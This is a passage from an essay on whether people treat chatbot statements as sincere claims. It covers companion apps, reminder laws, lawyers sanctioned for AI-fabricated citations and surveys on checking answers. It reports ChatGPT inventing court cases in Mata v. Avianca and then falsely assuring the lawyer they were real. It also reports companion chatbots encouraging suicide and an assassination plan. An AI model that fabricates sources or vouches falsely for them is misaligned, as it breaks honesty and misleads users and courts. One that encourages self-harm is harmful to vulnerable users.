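People's behaviour after a conversation ends might be a better guide. The University of Exeter's *“Fictional” chatbots help explain popularity of artificial intelligence* summarises the philosopher Tom Roberts's argument for fictionalism, which is based on this behaviour. People grow fond of chatbots, but they have few qualms about rebooting them, wiping their memories or switching them off. They also don't worry that a chatbot is bored or lonely when no one is talking to it. This would be strange if they thought it had a mind, but it makes sense if they regard it as a fictional character, because readers can love a character and still put the book down.

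The press release presents this as something "a new study shows". Neuroscience News' *AI Make-Believe Allows Deep Emotional Bonds Without Moral Guilt* goes further and lists as a "key fact" that users feel "zero moral guilt" about resetting a chatbot. But Roberts's paper, *Talkative AI and the fiction of artificial minds* (2026), is philosophy. In the abstract, Roberts asks how a system without a body could have the kinds of feeling and perception that seem to depend on one, then proposes that people who doubt chatbots have minds can treat them as fictional speakers. The abstract reports no survey or experiment, so the claim about qualms is a premise of the argument and needs evidence from elsewhere.

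Some of that evidence counts against pretense. Guingrich and Graziano recount that Italy imposed sanctions on Replika in 2023 over the risk of exposing children to erotic content, and that its owner removed such content for everyone. Many users felt that their chatbot's personality had changed, and for some it was like a real breakup. Roberts could answer that viewers also grieve when a television series kills off a favourite character. The users' distress alone doesn't show whether they were sorry for themselves or for Replika, which is the question that matters.

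Even if users really have no qualms, that isn't enough to prove Roberts's point. Plenty of people sincerely believe that pigs can suffer and buy bacon without guilt, so people can hold a belief without the worries that ought to go with it. People also switch off calculators without qualms, so a lack of qualms fits the text reading at least as well as the pretense reading. And a lack of guilt is weak evidence about whether users take chatbot statements as assertions, since passengers hold a railway company to its timetable without feeling any concern for the company.

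In earlier work, Roberts and a colleague suggested that people become more attached to a chatbot the more they imagine it carrying on with its life between conversations, as sitcom viewers imagine that the characters have been busy since the last episode. This idea would be more useful to test. Researchers could ask a user what her companion was doing while she was at work. If she believes in the companion, she should think the question has a true answer. If she is pretending, she should be happy to make one up, and if she sees only software, she should say it wasn't doing anything.

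### Reminding users that a chatbot is not human

Lawmakers have assumed that some users forget they are talking to a chatbot. *Ask the expert* (Higley, 2026) describes a New York law that requires companion apps to remind users at least every three hours that they aren't talking to a human, and that the companion "is unable to feel human emotion". California passed a similar law in October 2025, aimed mainly at protecting minors.

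Celeste Campos-Castillo of Michigan State University, whom Higley interviewed, thinks such reminders may not work and could do harm. She and Linnea Laestadius make this argument in a commentary in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*. She says several studies have found that people attached to a chatbot already know it isn't human. Reminders might even deepen the attachment. People confide in chatbots partly because they expect a machine not to judge them, and confiding tends to strengthen the bond. A reminder might also distress a lonely person by stressing that their only companion is out of reach. Campos-Castillo fears that in the worst case it could encourage thoughts of suicide as a way to join the chatbot.

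These worries are reasonable, but they come from combining findings about other things, and she calls for research on the reminders themselves. Even if people confide in machines and confiding builds attachment, it doesn't follow that a reminder makes anyone confide more. In the experiment that PsyPost reported, people told more to a chatbot introduced as human, which suggests that a reminder might make people confide less.

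The claim that users already know their companions aren't human has better support. It agrees with what Ayrin and the others said, although some people on Reddit asked whether they had been talking to a human. But users can know that a companion isn't human without treating it as make-believe. Dog owners know that their dogs aren't human and firmly believe that the dogs love them. A Replika user could think of her companion in the same way, as something nonhuman that really cares about her and means what it says. She would already know the first half of New York's reminder, but she would disagree with the second half, about emotion. The users' average of 3.60 out of 7 for subjective experience suggests that some of them might disagree with it too.

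### Acting on a companion's words

Some philosophers find fictionalism reassuring because it implies that users who become attached to chatbots aren't confused. In *Chatbot-fictionalism and empathetic AI*, Friend and Goffin (2025) accept that the comparison with fiction is illuminating, but argue that it doesn't resolve the ethical concerns, including emotional dependency, exploitation and delusion. It is difficult to tell how users take a chatbot's statements when something said in the game of make-believe changes what they do outside it.

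Voinea and colleagues begin with three of the worst cases. A Belgian man and a teenager killed themselves after conversations with chatbots, and another man set out to assassinate Queen Elizabeth II with his companion chatbot's encouragement, although Guingrich and Graziano say he had wanted to before he had the chatbot. Voinea and colleagues still defend fictionalism. They point to reports that suicides among young men increased after Goethe published *The Sorrows of Young Werther* in 1774. Readers didn't have to believe Werther existed for his story to affect them, so a person can act on a fiction, even disastrously, without mistaking it for fact.

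That explains how a character can influence someone's feelings and plans, but it doesn't explain as well why someone would act on a character's factual advice. Suppose that a companion playing a kindly nurse tells a user that she can safely take two painkillers together, and she takes them. She must have accepted a claim about real painkillers. People do learn facts from fiction. Mallory mentions a viewer who learns from the film *Fargo* that Fargo is in North Dakota, but that viewer presumably assumes that the film-makers didn't move the city. The user needs a similar reason to think that the nurse's advice is accurate, and the make-believe can't give her one. It may be why she was talking to a nurse, but whether she takes the pills depends on how far she trusts the software, or the speaker she takes it to be.

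Voinea and colleagues call companion chatbots "leaky" fiction because their design makes it hard to keep the game separate from real life. Unlike a novel, which has chapters and a last page, a companion is available all day in what looks like an ordinary messaging app, remembers earlier conversations and comments on the user's actual problems. The researchers suppose that most users can still separate the game from real life, and that children, teenagers and people with insecure attachments find it harder, but they give no figures. Character.AI seems to have seen a risk too. According to Bell, in late 2024 it replaced its notice with a longer one, which adds that what a character says "should not be relied upon as fact or advice".

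### From companions to ordinary questions

Roberts similarly warns that chatbots can discuss news, polls and politics, and that a friendly character may persuade users of falsehoods. A false statement about an election can persuade only someone who takes it as more than a line in a story. So even a fictionalist expects users to believe some of what these characters tell them about the real world.

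When companion users say they are pretending, they are nearly always talking about the companion itself, not the information it gives. Ayrin said Leo wasn't real, but she didn't say she would treat his directions to the station as make-believe. A user might ask her companion whether it missed her and, a minute later, ask when the pharmacy closes. She can enjoy being told it missed her even if that is false, but she needs the pharmacy's closing time to be correct.

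People who ask an ordinary chatbot the pharmacy question have usually not given it a name or a personality, and it has no role to break. Most of the signs that reveal pretense on Character.AI are therefore missing. These people might still be engaged in a much more minimal pretense, as Mallory thinks, but the behavior of Replika and Character.AI users is poor evidence for that, because those users chose an app that offers them characters.

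A fairer test would have one companion chatbot tell a user two false things, that it missed her and that the pharmacy is open until eight when it closes at six. Researchers could then ask her whether each statement was a lie and, if she says yes, whether she means that literally. If she seriously accuses it of lying only about the pharmacy, she is pretending about her companion's feelings but not about the pharmacy.

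## Lawyers and other professionals who filed fabricated citations

Lawyers are responsible for the court decisions they cite, and a judge can fine them for citing one that doesn't exist. Many have still copied invented decisions from chatbots into court papers. When a judge notices, the lawyer usually has to explain what happened, sometimes under oath. These explanations are a rare record of what people say they thought a chatbot was doing when they relied on it, though the lawyers had a lot to lose, which may have influenced what they said.

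### Mata v. Avianca

The best-known case ended in New York in June 2023. Judge Castel's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023) recounts it, using the lawyers' testimony and the chat history. Roberto Mata had sued the airline Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart hit his knee during a flight. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the suit because he had missed the two-year deadline in the Montreal Convention, a treaty on air travel. One of Mata's lawyers, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the deadline.

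Schwartz had about 30 years' experience, but only in state courts, and his firm's research service had limited access to federal cases. He turned to ChatGPT, which he had heard about from relatives and the press but had never used. He testified that he "falsely assumed" it was "like a super search engine".

He first told ChatGPT to "argue that the statute of limitations is tolled by bankruptcy of defendant" ("tolled" means paused). It replied with some general law and agreed that a bankruptcy pauses the deadline, but cited no cases. His later prompts included "show me specific holdings in federal cases" and "show me more cases", and Castel writes that the chatbot "complied by making them up".

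These prompts only partly support what Schwartz said about a search engine. People do look for more cases in a database, but they don't tell it to argue, as they would a junior lawyer or a program that writes.

Schwartz cited the cases in a court filing. His colleague Peter LoDuca signed it because Schwartz wasn't admitted to practise in that court. Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers reported that they couldn't find most of the cases. Schwartz had also looked for one of them, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, and couldn't find it. It is unclear from his testimony whether he looked before or after the first filing. He told the court he had assumed that "ChatGPT is finding that case somewhere", and that it might be unpublished or hard to get.

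In April the court ordered the lawyers to produce the decisions, and they sent in excerpts that ChatGPT had generated. One of the decisions, *Varghese*, starts as a claim over one man's death and turns into another man's complaint about an overbooked flight. Judge Castel called its legal analysis "gibberish".

Castel imposed a single $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm. He also ordered them to write to Mata and to every judge ChatGPT had named as the author of an invented opinion. He was punishing them for their delay in admitting the mistake as well as for the mistake itself, and wrote that the record would have looked quite different if they had come clean in March or April.

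### "Is Varghese a real case"

At some point Schwartz asked ChatGPT "Is Varghese a real case" and "Are the other cases you provided fake". ChatGPT answered that the cases were real and that he could find them in Westlaw and LexisNexis, the two main American legal databases.

Schwartz asked ChatGPT to vouch for itself, as one might ask a witness, "Are you telling me the truth?" On its face, this is the clearest sign of the claim reading in any of these cases, since someone who doubts a search result runs another search or opens the document. He wrote in a May 25 affidavit that ChatGPT had provided the opinions and "assured the reliability of its content", which seems to mean that the answer had satisfied him. He was also passing the court's challenge back to the chatbot, as we would expect on Brandom's account of assertion from someone who has repeated another speaker's claim.

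Twelve days later he gave a different account. He said he had asked ChatGPT about *Varghese* only after the court's May 4 order threatened sanctions, when he already "highly suspected" that the case was fake. He said ChatGPT's assurance confirmed his suspicion that it was answering "without regard for the truth". If so, he was testing the chatbot, as the WildChat user did by asking for the full passage from Pausanias, and did not trust its answer.

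Castel found the two accounts contradictory and treated them as evidence of bad faith. He also rejected Schwartz's claim that before May he could not imagine ChatGPT inventing several cases, since by then Schwartz had failed to find *Varghese* and knew that the court had failed too. So there is good evidence of what Schwartz typed, but not of when he typed it or whether he believed the reply. Even his second account hints that he took ChatGPT's statements as claims, because in it he complains of disregard for the truth, a fault people usually find in a speaker rather than a search engine.

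If Schwartz thought ChatGPT was a search engine finding real decisions, he was relying on the claims of the judges who had supposedly written them. In his view, ChatGPT was only passing those claims on, like the airport loudspeaker that carries an announcement. The three readings don't quite cover this possibility. The text reading is the closest, because he would have attributed no claim to the chatbot itself. A fabricated citation is an unusual falsehood because it attributes words to someone else, so it can deceive a lawyer who has never thought of the chatbot as claiming anything.

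### Ayinde, and a judge's own order

The leading English case is *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey*, in which the claimant's lawyers cited five cases that didn't exist. According to New Law Journal's *Judge highlights perils of fake cases* (2025), the solicitors called these "cosmetic errors". Mr Justice Ritchie referred the legal team to their regulators and made them pay costs. But he couldn't establish that AI had produced the citations, so the first ruling isn't evidence of how anyone took a chatbot's answer.

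In June 2025 two more senior judges considered *Ayinde* together with another case involving fictitious citations. New Law Journal's *Hazards of gen AI & fictitious cases* (2025) reports that they decided against contempt proceedings for the two lawyers involved. They also told law firm partners and the heads of barristers' chambers to make sure that everyone working there understood their duties when using AI.

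By 2026 American judges had lost patience with lawyers who said they hadn't known AI could fabricate citations. In February the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, fined the lawyer Heather Hersh $2,500 over a brief with 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements. According to *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* (Elrod, 2026), Hersh first said she had relied on "publicly available versions of the cases". The court searched the free databases she named and found none of the quotations. When it asked her directly about AI, she said she had used it only to organize her arguments and break up long paragraphs. The court didn't believe that either, and concluded that AI had written much or all of the brief. Chief Judge Elrod added that ignorance of the risk was no longer an excuse, if it ever had been.

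In October the same court dealt with fabrications in a judge's own order. Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi had temporarily blocked a state law restricting diversity programmes in schools and colleges. *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties* (Robinson, 2026) reports that his July 2025 order named 11 plaintiffs who had never been parties to the case, attributed phrases to the law that weren't in it, and cited statements from four people who, the appeals court said, "may not even exist". Wingate replaced the order after the state complained, but the new version still cited a nonexistent case. The Fifth Circuit threw out a later injunction he had issued and gave the case to another judge, but imposed no sanction.

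In a letter to the federal courts' administrative office, Wingate (2025) wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, "strictly as a foundational drafting assistant", and that an early draft had then gone onto the public docket without the usual review. He called this "a lapse in human oversight". Wingate describes Perplexity purely as an instrument, but he doesn't report what the clerk, who read its output, thought of it.

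### What the lawyers said in their defence

404 Media's *18 Lawyers Caught Using AI Explain Why They Did It* collects explanations that American lawyers gave to courts up to September 2025. Most of them fall into three groups, depending on whose word the lawyer relied on.

| Explanation | Example from 404 Media | Whose word the lawyer relied on |
|---|---|---|
| The tool looks up real cases | A Louisiana lawyer checked her citations with a Westlaw product without realising that it used AI | The courts', as she thought |
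| Somebody else wrote the draft | A Florida lawyer hired a freelance paralegal and didn't look up the cases in the draft | The paralegal's |
| They knew they had to check, but slipped | Michigan lawyers said an internet failure near a midnight deadline disrupted their usual checks | Nobody's, by their own account |

By his own account, Schwartz belongs in the first group. The mistake may now be easier to make, because search engines display AI answers. In November 2026 a senior prosecutor in England, Ravinder Dhillon, cited an imaginary case to the High Court. *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes the Guardian as understanding that the reference came from an AI response during an internet search. Two judges called the explanation they were given "unsatisfactory". Someone who finds an invented case this way may not realise that a chatbot wrote the answer, and would then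 have no view about whether the chatbot makes claims.

Lawyers who use specialist products have more reason to think they are searching a database, but those products also produce fabricated information. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a study that found error rates of 17% to 33% in legal research tools that look up documents before answering.

The second group is the largest. According to 404 Media, lawyers most often blamed their assistants. One Texas lawyer, who still used a dictation phone, told the court that he had discovered "to his dismay" that his law clerk had drafted a filing with AI. LoDuca also belongs in this group, as, in effect, does Judge Wingate. None of these people knowingly read a chatbot's answer. They relied on a colleague, so their testimony can't show how that colleague understood the chatbot's statements. The colleague, usually a clerk, paralegal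 or freelancer, rarely appears in the record except through the employer's account.

The third group regarded AI output as something to verify, but this doesn't clearly favour the text reading, since a careful lawyer would also verify a case that a junior colleague told her about. Some lawyers fit more than one group. One in Washington, D.C., used an AI product from Lexis as a "natural language search engine" and admitted ignoring its warning to double-check the citations.

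In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford looked at a larger set of 114 American cases involving lawyers. She says that in many of them the lawyer hadn't understood that AI tools could produce inaccurate results. She also found that 90% of the firms were solo practices or had no more than 25 lawyers. Such firms often have less money for databases and fewer people to check a draft, so their lawyers may have relied on chatbots because they lacked better options, whether or not they took the answers as sincere claims.

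### Outside the legal profession

Other professionals have made the same mistake. The Norwegian municipality of Tromsø cited nonexistent research in a report on its schools, and the consultancy Deloitte refunded the Australian government part of its fee for a report with invented references. These cases are weaker evidence than *Mata* of how people understood the chatbot's statements, because a consultancy that gives a refund doesn't have to hand over its chat history, and its staff aren't cross-examined about what they thought the software was.

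Expert witnesses are closer to the lawyers' position. Fortune (2025) mentions that a judge struck out expert testimony from a data scientist at Anthropic because it contained a fabrication by Anthropic's software. This error, at least, is hard to attribute to ignorance, because someone in that job very likely knew that language models invent things.

A British police officer treated the output of Microsoft's Copilot as text to use rather than as claims to believe. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report, describes how the officer uploaded a transcript of interviews with a mother in an assault case and asked for a victim statement that would achieve the highest sentence and "make a judge or reader weep". The Court of Appeal said that no officer should ever prepare a witness statement in this way. The officer wanted text to put before a judge and did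 not treat it as anyone's testimony, although the judge was supposed to take it as the mother's. Schwartz's first prompt, "argue that", was a similar request. He seems to have started out wanting text and ended up relying on it as fact.

### Counting the cases

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps the most widely used list of these cases. It contained 2,334 cases in November 2026, according to Robert (2026) in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. Charlotin explains in *AI Hallucination Cases* that he counts decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that someone had relied on AI-fabricated material, usually a fake citation. He also includes some decisions where AI use was alleged but not confirmed. He leaves out fake citations that no judge has discussed. Some entries record only a warning.

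Most of the people on the list aren't lawyers. Vaquill, a legal data company, downloaded the list on October 12, 2026 and counted 1,492 American entries, of which 885 involved people representing themselves, 587 involved lawyers, and about 20 involved judges, experts and others. A year earlier, Pfefferkorn had found nearly the same proportion, with 160 cases involving self-represented people and 114 involving lawyers. The Guardian's reporting suggests that self-represented people make up most of the British cases too, often in employment tribunals.

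UK totals depend heavily on how cases are counted. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments and found at least 25 cases in England and Wales in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other AI problems. Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, had counted 100 cases by late October, but that total covers the whole UK and includes suspected cases.

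Charlotin's quarterly figures fell during 2026, from 462 to 435 to 376, with 117 in the fourth quarter by November 23. He mostly credits better AI models and tools, which is plausible. If he is right, we can't tell from the fall whether users have become more sceptical. Some errors may also have become harder to catch. Elrod notes that AI now often attributes false quotations to real cases, so looking up the case name won't expose the error.

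Nobody knows how many court filings contain AI-generated material, so the list can't give a rate. The number must be large. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites an industry report that found most legal professionals use general-purpose AI tools at work, and a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used AI on the job, up from 80% a year earlier. These figures don't measure how many users check the output. Charlotin himself doesn't think there are many cases, "all things considered".

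The list is also a poor sample of users because it includes only people who failed to catch an error, and a better count wouldn't fix that. It leaves out lawyers who look up every case a chatbot gives them, as well as those who trust the chatbot completely and happen to get real cases. It therefore can't show whether people who see a chatbot as a speaker are more likely to miss errors.

### Trust and carelessness

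Courts have little need to find out how a lawyer understood the chatbot. Michigan Public's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026) explains that lawyers are penalized under a long-standing rule that holds them responsible for the accuracy of their filings, however they produced them. A lawyer who files fabricated citations breaks this rule whether she thought ChatGPT had sincerely assured her or thought it was a faulty database.

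The penalties also give lawyers a reason to claim that the chatbot fooled them, and Castel and Elrod both disbelieved important parts of what lawyers told them. Now that judges have stopped accepting ignorance as an excuse, lawyers may offer others, so a change in excuses over the years would be weak evidence that lawyers think about chatbots differently. None of these lawyers claimed to have been pretending that the chatbot was a colleague, but few judges would have been impressed by that claim, so its absence is weak evidence too.

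Carelessness is the main alternative to explanations based on how the lawyers understood ChatGPT's statements, because people can fail to check a source without having any particular idea of what it is. LoDuca never used ChatGPT. He signed two documents containing invented cases because Schwartz, whom he had worked with for more than 25 years, had given them to him. He told the court that it "never crossed my mind" that the cases were bogus. Schwartz said of ChatGPT, "I just never thought it could be made up." The two men describe almost the same state of mind, though LoDuca was talking about an old colleague and Schwartz about a website he had never used before. Schwartz may have trusted ChatGPT the way LoDuca trusted him, or neither man may have given his source much thought.

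## Whether people check what chatbots tell them

The lawyers who filed invented cases had a duty to look them up, and a judge or an opponent eventually did. Most people who read a chatbot's answer have no such duty, and nobody sees whether they check it. Researchers have tried to find out through surveys and records of what people click and type.

### What people say

Most people say they don't trust chatbots for news. According to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), part of a yearly international survey, 20% of respondents trust news from AI chatbots, while 37% trust most news most of the time. Press Gazette reports a figure of 6% for chatbots in the UK. But only about 10% of all respondents get news from chatbots weekly, so these figures mostly reflect the views of people who don't. Among people who get news from chatbots, 44% trust it, compared with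 17% of those who don't.

Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) studied AI in general, not just chatbots, in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*. They surveyed over 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025, according to the news site Bailiwick Express. KPMG (2025), the accountancy firm that helped produce the study, reports that only 46% were willing to trust AI systems, yet in the part of the survey about work, 66% said they relied on AI output without evaluating its accuracy.

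The two figures describe different groups, and the 66% depends on the question's wording, so the gap between what people think of AI and how they use it may be smaller than it looks. The Australian results give the item as "relied on AI output at work without evaluating its accuracy", which 57% of Australians said they had done (University of Melbourne and KPMG, 2025). On that wording, an employee who once pasted an unchecked summary into an email counts the same as one who never checks anything.

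In May 2025, Warren, Eser and colleagues surveyed 1,000 US adults who used a chatbot at least once a month (*When Should I Trust This?*, 2026). Respondents said how often they took each of seven steps to verify an answer, from "never" to "always". Almost 95% verified answers some of the time, while 39 people never did and 14 always did. The 95% presumably includes anyone who rarely asks a friend about an answer and never takes any other step to check it.

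Two thirds of people at work rely on AI output without checking it at least occasionally, and nearly everyone checks it at least occasionally. The two groups overlap because most people check only some of the time.

Warren and colleagues' respondents most often checked chatbot answers by looking for more information online, reading the sources the chatbot provided or seeing what other people had said about the topic. They were least likely to compare several chatbots or ask the chatbot how confident it was. They may still have seen the chatbot as a speaker who could be asked to back up its answer, because people who doubt a witness also prefer to ask somebody else, and few users would think of requesting a "confidence level or rating", the survey's wording.

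Their reasons for checking don't favour any one reading either. The most common were to be sure of the facts for themselves (59%) and to be sure before passing them on (52%). The second reason fits the text reading, since someone who repeats an instrument's output has to vouch for it. But a careful person also checks a rumour before repeating it. On average, respondents neither agreed nor disagreed with the statement "I assume that AI responses are accurate unless proven otherwise".

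### What people click and type

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) records behaviour directly. In March 2025, 900 US adults let Pew track their browsing through an app. Of their 68,879 Google searches, 18% produced an AI summary, a short text shown with the results that usually links to several sources. These summaries make plain statements as a chatbot does, though not in a conversation, and the reader can check them with one click. The table shows how often people took some possible next steps.

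| What the person did next | Page with an AI summary | Page without one |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked a source cited in the summary | 1% | Not applicable |
| Clicked an ordinary search result | 8% | 15% |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

The 1% figure is probably a little too low. Pew couldn't see the summaries people saw, so it repeated the searches in April and collected up to three links from each new summary. It would have missed clicks on a fourth link, or on a source that had since disappeared. Even if the true figure were two or three times as high, people would still leave nearly all of these sources unopened.

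The difference between the two columns is harder to interpret because the searches that produced summaries differed from those that didn't. Google showed summaries for 53% of searches with ten or more words but only 8% of those with one or two. Someone who types one or two words often wants a particular website and clicks through to it, whereas someone who types a whole question may want only a one-sentence answer. Some people who saw a summary would have stopped at the results page even without one.

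Clicking is also an imperfect measure of checking. A person can check a summary by reading the snippets below it or by searching again, and can click on a source without doubting the summary. When the Reuters Institute asked people why they click through from chatbots to news stories, 51% said they wanted more detail. But they were more likely than users of search engines or social media to say they wanted to verify the news. A third of people who use chatbots for news also ask them to assess whether a source is reliable.

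Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) covers 9,830 conversations with Claude from one week in January 2026, all with several messages on each side. Anthropic used one of its models to record whether users did each of 11 things. Users questioned Claude's reasoning in 15.8% of the conversations and checked facts in 8.7%.

Users checked facts in 5.5% of conversations where Claude had produced something like a document, an app or a piece of code, compared with 9.2% of other conversations. Anthropic suggests that polished work may look finished, that accuracy may matter less in such tasks, or that users may be testing the result elsewhere. A programmer might run the code, for example, and that check would not appear in the conversation.

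The same problem affects the overall figure of 8.7%. Someone who looks up a date in a new tab leaves no trace in the conversation, nor does someone who compares the answer with what she already knows. Many conversations, such as requests for a birthday poem, also contain little to check. The figure could also overstate how much people check, because a conversation with dozens of factual statements would count even if the user checked only one.

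### Do people exaggerate how much they check?

The Reuters Institute found that 4% of all respondents in 27 countries and territories always or often click through from a chatbot to the original news source. Only 9% of respondents used chatbots for news at all, so the share among users is roughly 44%. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports a lower figure from a British survey of ChatGPT users, in which one in four say they click through to links. The survey comes from a study published by a trade body for online publishers, who lose money when readers don't click.

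These figures are far above Pew's 1%, but they are percentages of people, while Pew's is a percentage of page visits. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot 50 questions in a month, four of them about her health, and checks only the answers to those four. She can truthfully say both that she sometimes verifies answers and that she has relied on answers without evaluating them. A complete record of her browsing would show that she checked 8% of the answers.

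That example can account for people who say they "sometimes" check, but someone who clicks through "always or often" should do so after much more than 1% of answers. Part of the difference may be that people who get news from chatbots are unusually interested in news, while Google shows its summaries to everyone, including people looking up an actor's age. The Reuters Institute also warns that people may misremember what they do or give the answer that makes them look good. Some exaggeration seems likely, but these figures can't show how much.

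To measure it, researchers would need to compare what the same people say and do, which none of these studies did. Pew is in a good position to try, because the people whose browsing it tracks belong to a survey panel. It could ask them how often they open the sources in AI summaries, then count how often they do. It could also ask why they left a particular source unopened. They might say that they already knew the answer, that it didn't matter, or that they took the summary's word for it. Only the last reason suggests that they took the summary's statements as sincere claims.

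Warren and colleagues also interviewed eight young chatbot users. One said she would click on a source, then added that she probably wouldn't want to if she was in a rush, because it would mean extra work. In a survey, she could have described herself as someone who checks sources.

### Do warnings make people more careful?

Chatbot companies try to get users to check answers with notices such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes." Researchers in Germany tested a somewhat stronger notice in October 2023. They asked 508 adults to imagine that a friend wanted advice about sunscreen containing nanoparticles, and showed them a conversation on the subject with a chatbot called ChatAI. Half first read a disclaimer that ChatAI's data sources were unknown and might be of poor quality.

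The disclaimer had no significant effect on how trustworthy participants found ChatAI or how credible they found its information. With the disclaimer, they rated it slightly less objective, but the difference was smaller than the minimum the researchers had decided in advance would matter. Participants' general attitude to chatbots affected all three ratings far more.

One possible reason is that many participants didn't absorb the notice, since 55% failed a question about whether they had received it. But the result was much the same among those who passed. The notice was also very general, and everything ChatAI said was correct, so participants who ignored the warning were not misled. Chen and colleagues' video about how language models choose words did make people warier of self-contradictory answers, perhaps because it gave them something specific to look for.

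The disclaimer's failure is weak evidence of how participants took ChatAI's statements. A source's bad data is a reason for caution whether the source is a speaker or an instrument, so participants who understood the disclaimer and dismissed it were ignoring good advice either way.

In February 2024 the researchers showed the same information to 1,059 new participants and attributed it either to ChatAI or to a scientist, "Prof. Dr. J. Schmidt". Participants rated the scientist as more trustworthy than the chatbot (5.64 out of 7 against 5.11) and the information as more credible when it was attributed to the scientist (5.38 against 4.96). The researchers had expected people to trust the chatbot more, because machines seem free of personal bias. In Böhm and colleagues' experiments, knowing that ChatGPT had written some advice lowered people's opinion of the author but not of the text.

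ChatAI scored fairly high, 5.11, on a scale that covers integrity and goodwill as well as expertise. That may not mean participants saw the chatbot as a speaker that can have these qualities. People who thought that software can be neither honest nor dishonest may still have picked a number because the questionnaire asked for one.

### Confidence labels and sources

A chatbot could flag only its doubtful answers instead of warning people about every answer. Warren and colleagues tested this in June 2025 with 5,151 Americans who used AI at least monthly. Each participant saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Some answers were wrong, and the wrong answer about the drug gave a starting dose five times too high.

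All but one group also saw an indicator of how reliable the answer was. Depending on the group, this was a label saying that the chatbot had high or low confidence, a more prominent version of the same label, a percentage (85% or 30%), a set of icons for its sources, or the icons with a phrase such as "Plant experts agree". Participants rated the answer's accuracy and their trust in the chatbot, learned whether the answer was right, and then rated their trust again.

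Before participants learned which answers were right, they rated the right ones only slightly more accurate than the wrong ones, with averages of 3.78 and 3.63 out of 5. The confidence indicators made about as little difference. Participants who saw high confidence rated accuracy at 3.77, and those who saw low confidence rated it at 3.62.

Learning whether the answer was right affected trust much more. In the groups that had seen a confidence indicator, trust then rose by 0.45 points on the five-point scale if the answer was right and fell by 1.42 if it was wrong. After that, the type of indicator no longer made a detectable difference.

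The steep fall after a single error fits both the claim reading and the text reading, since people stop asking a stranger who gave them bad directions and also return a new kitchen scale that is wildly wrong. The experiment also encouraged a strong reaction, because the researchers announced that the answer was wrong and immediately asked for a new rating. Outside an experiment, a user may never learn that an answer was wrong, or may have seen a hundred correct answers from the same chatbot.

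Reactions to misplaced confidence could be more revealing, since listeners tend to hold a speaker who was sure and wrong more responsible than one who hedged. Warren and colleagues found that trust fell by an average of 0.57 points after a high-confidence answer and 0.41 after a low-confidence one, counting right and wrong answers together. They conclude that people judge confident errors especially harshly. But people who saw high confidence generally began with a better opinion of the chatbot, so their trust could drop more. If both groups ended with about the same trust, the larger drop only removed the advantage that the high-confidence label had given the chatbot, and participants weren't punishing it for sounding sure.

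The interviews suggest that people also disagree about what a confidence label means. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, others as the proportion of the answer that was right or that came from the cited source. One participant took high confidence to mean that the system had already verified the answer, so she wouldn't need to. Another paraphrased a low-confidence label as "we want to let you at least know we're trying". The "we" sounds like the company, so she may have taken the label as a message from the chatbot's makers, regardless of how she took the answer itself.

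### When checking isn't worth the time

Even if users rarely check a chatbot's answers, they may not be taking its word for things. Checking takes time, and a person who regards the chatbot purely as an instrument may also have good reason to skip it.

Suppose that a swimmer thinks of her chatbot as a readout and nothing more. She asks it when the local pool opens on Saturday. From experience, she reckons that it gets about 3 in 100 such questions wrong. A wrong answer would cost her a wasted trip of 40 minutes, and looking at the pool's website would take two. She should check only if

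chance of error × loss from an error > cost of checking

Here the left side is 0.03 × 40, or 1.2 minutes, which is less than two. Over 100 such questions, she would lose 120 minutes to three wasted trips if she never checked, and 200 minutes to checking if she always did. Checking the website saves her time only if the chatbot is wrong more than 5% of the time. The table shows how her decision changes with the circumstances, again using invented numbers.

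| Situation | Chance of error | Loss from an error | Average loss without checking | Cost of checking | Should she check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary swim | 3% | 40 minutes | 1.2 minutes | 2 minutes | No |
| The same swim, with a less accurate chatbot | 10% | 40 minutes | 4 minutes | 2 minutes | Yes |
| A competition she has trained for, worth 10 hours to her | 3% | 600 minutes | 18 minutes | 2 minutes | Yes |
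| An ordinary swim, with the pool's timetable quoted beside the answer | 3% | 40 minutes | 1.2 minutes | 15 seconds | Yes |

The calculation assumes that the website is always right. If the website is sometimes out of date, checking is worth even less. The calculation doesn't consider whether the swimmer thinks anyone has told her anything. If she had asked a neighbour who is wrong equally often, she would have the same reason not to check, although she would certainly take his answer as a claim. She would also make the same decision if she were pretending that the chatbot is a helpful lifeguard, as long as she really wanted to go swimming.

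The surveys offer some evidence that people weigh the effort of checking against the stakes in this way. In Warren and colleagues' survey, 39% said they double-check when a subject is important, and the interviewees preferred quoted excerpts to bare links because excerpts take less effort to check. In the experiment, participants trusted the medical answer less than the one about the snake plant. The low number of clicks in Pew's data also makes sense if most searches are about things like pool opening times.

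Chatbots have become more accurate since 2023, and many now look things up before answering. As errors become less likely, fewer answers are worth checking, whatever people think a chatbot is. So if future surveys show that people check less, this won't mean that more of them see chatbots as speakers.

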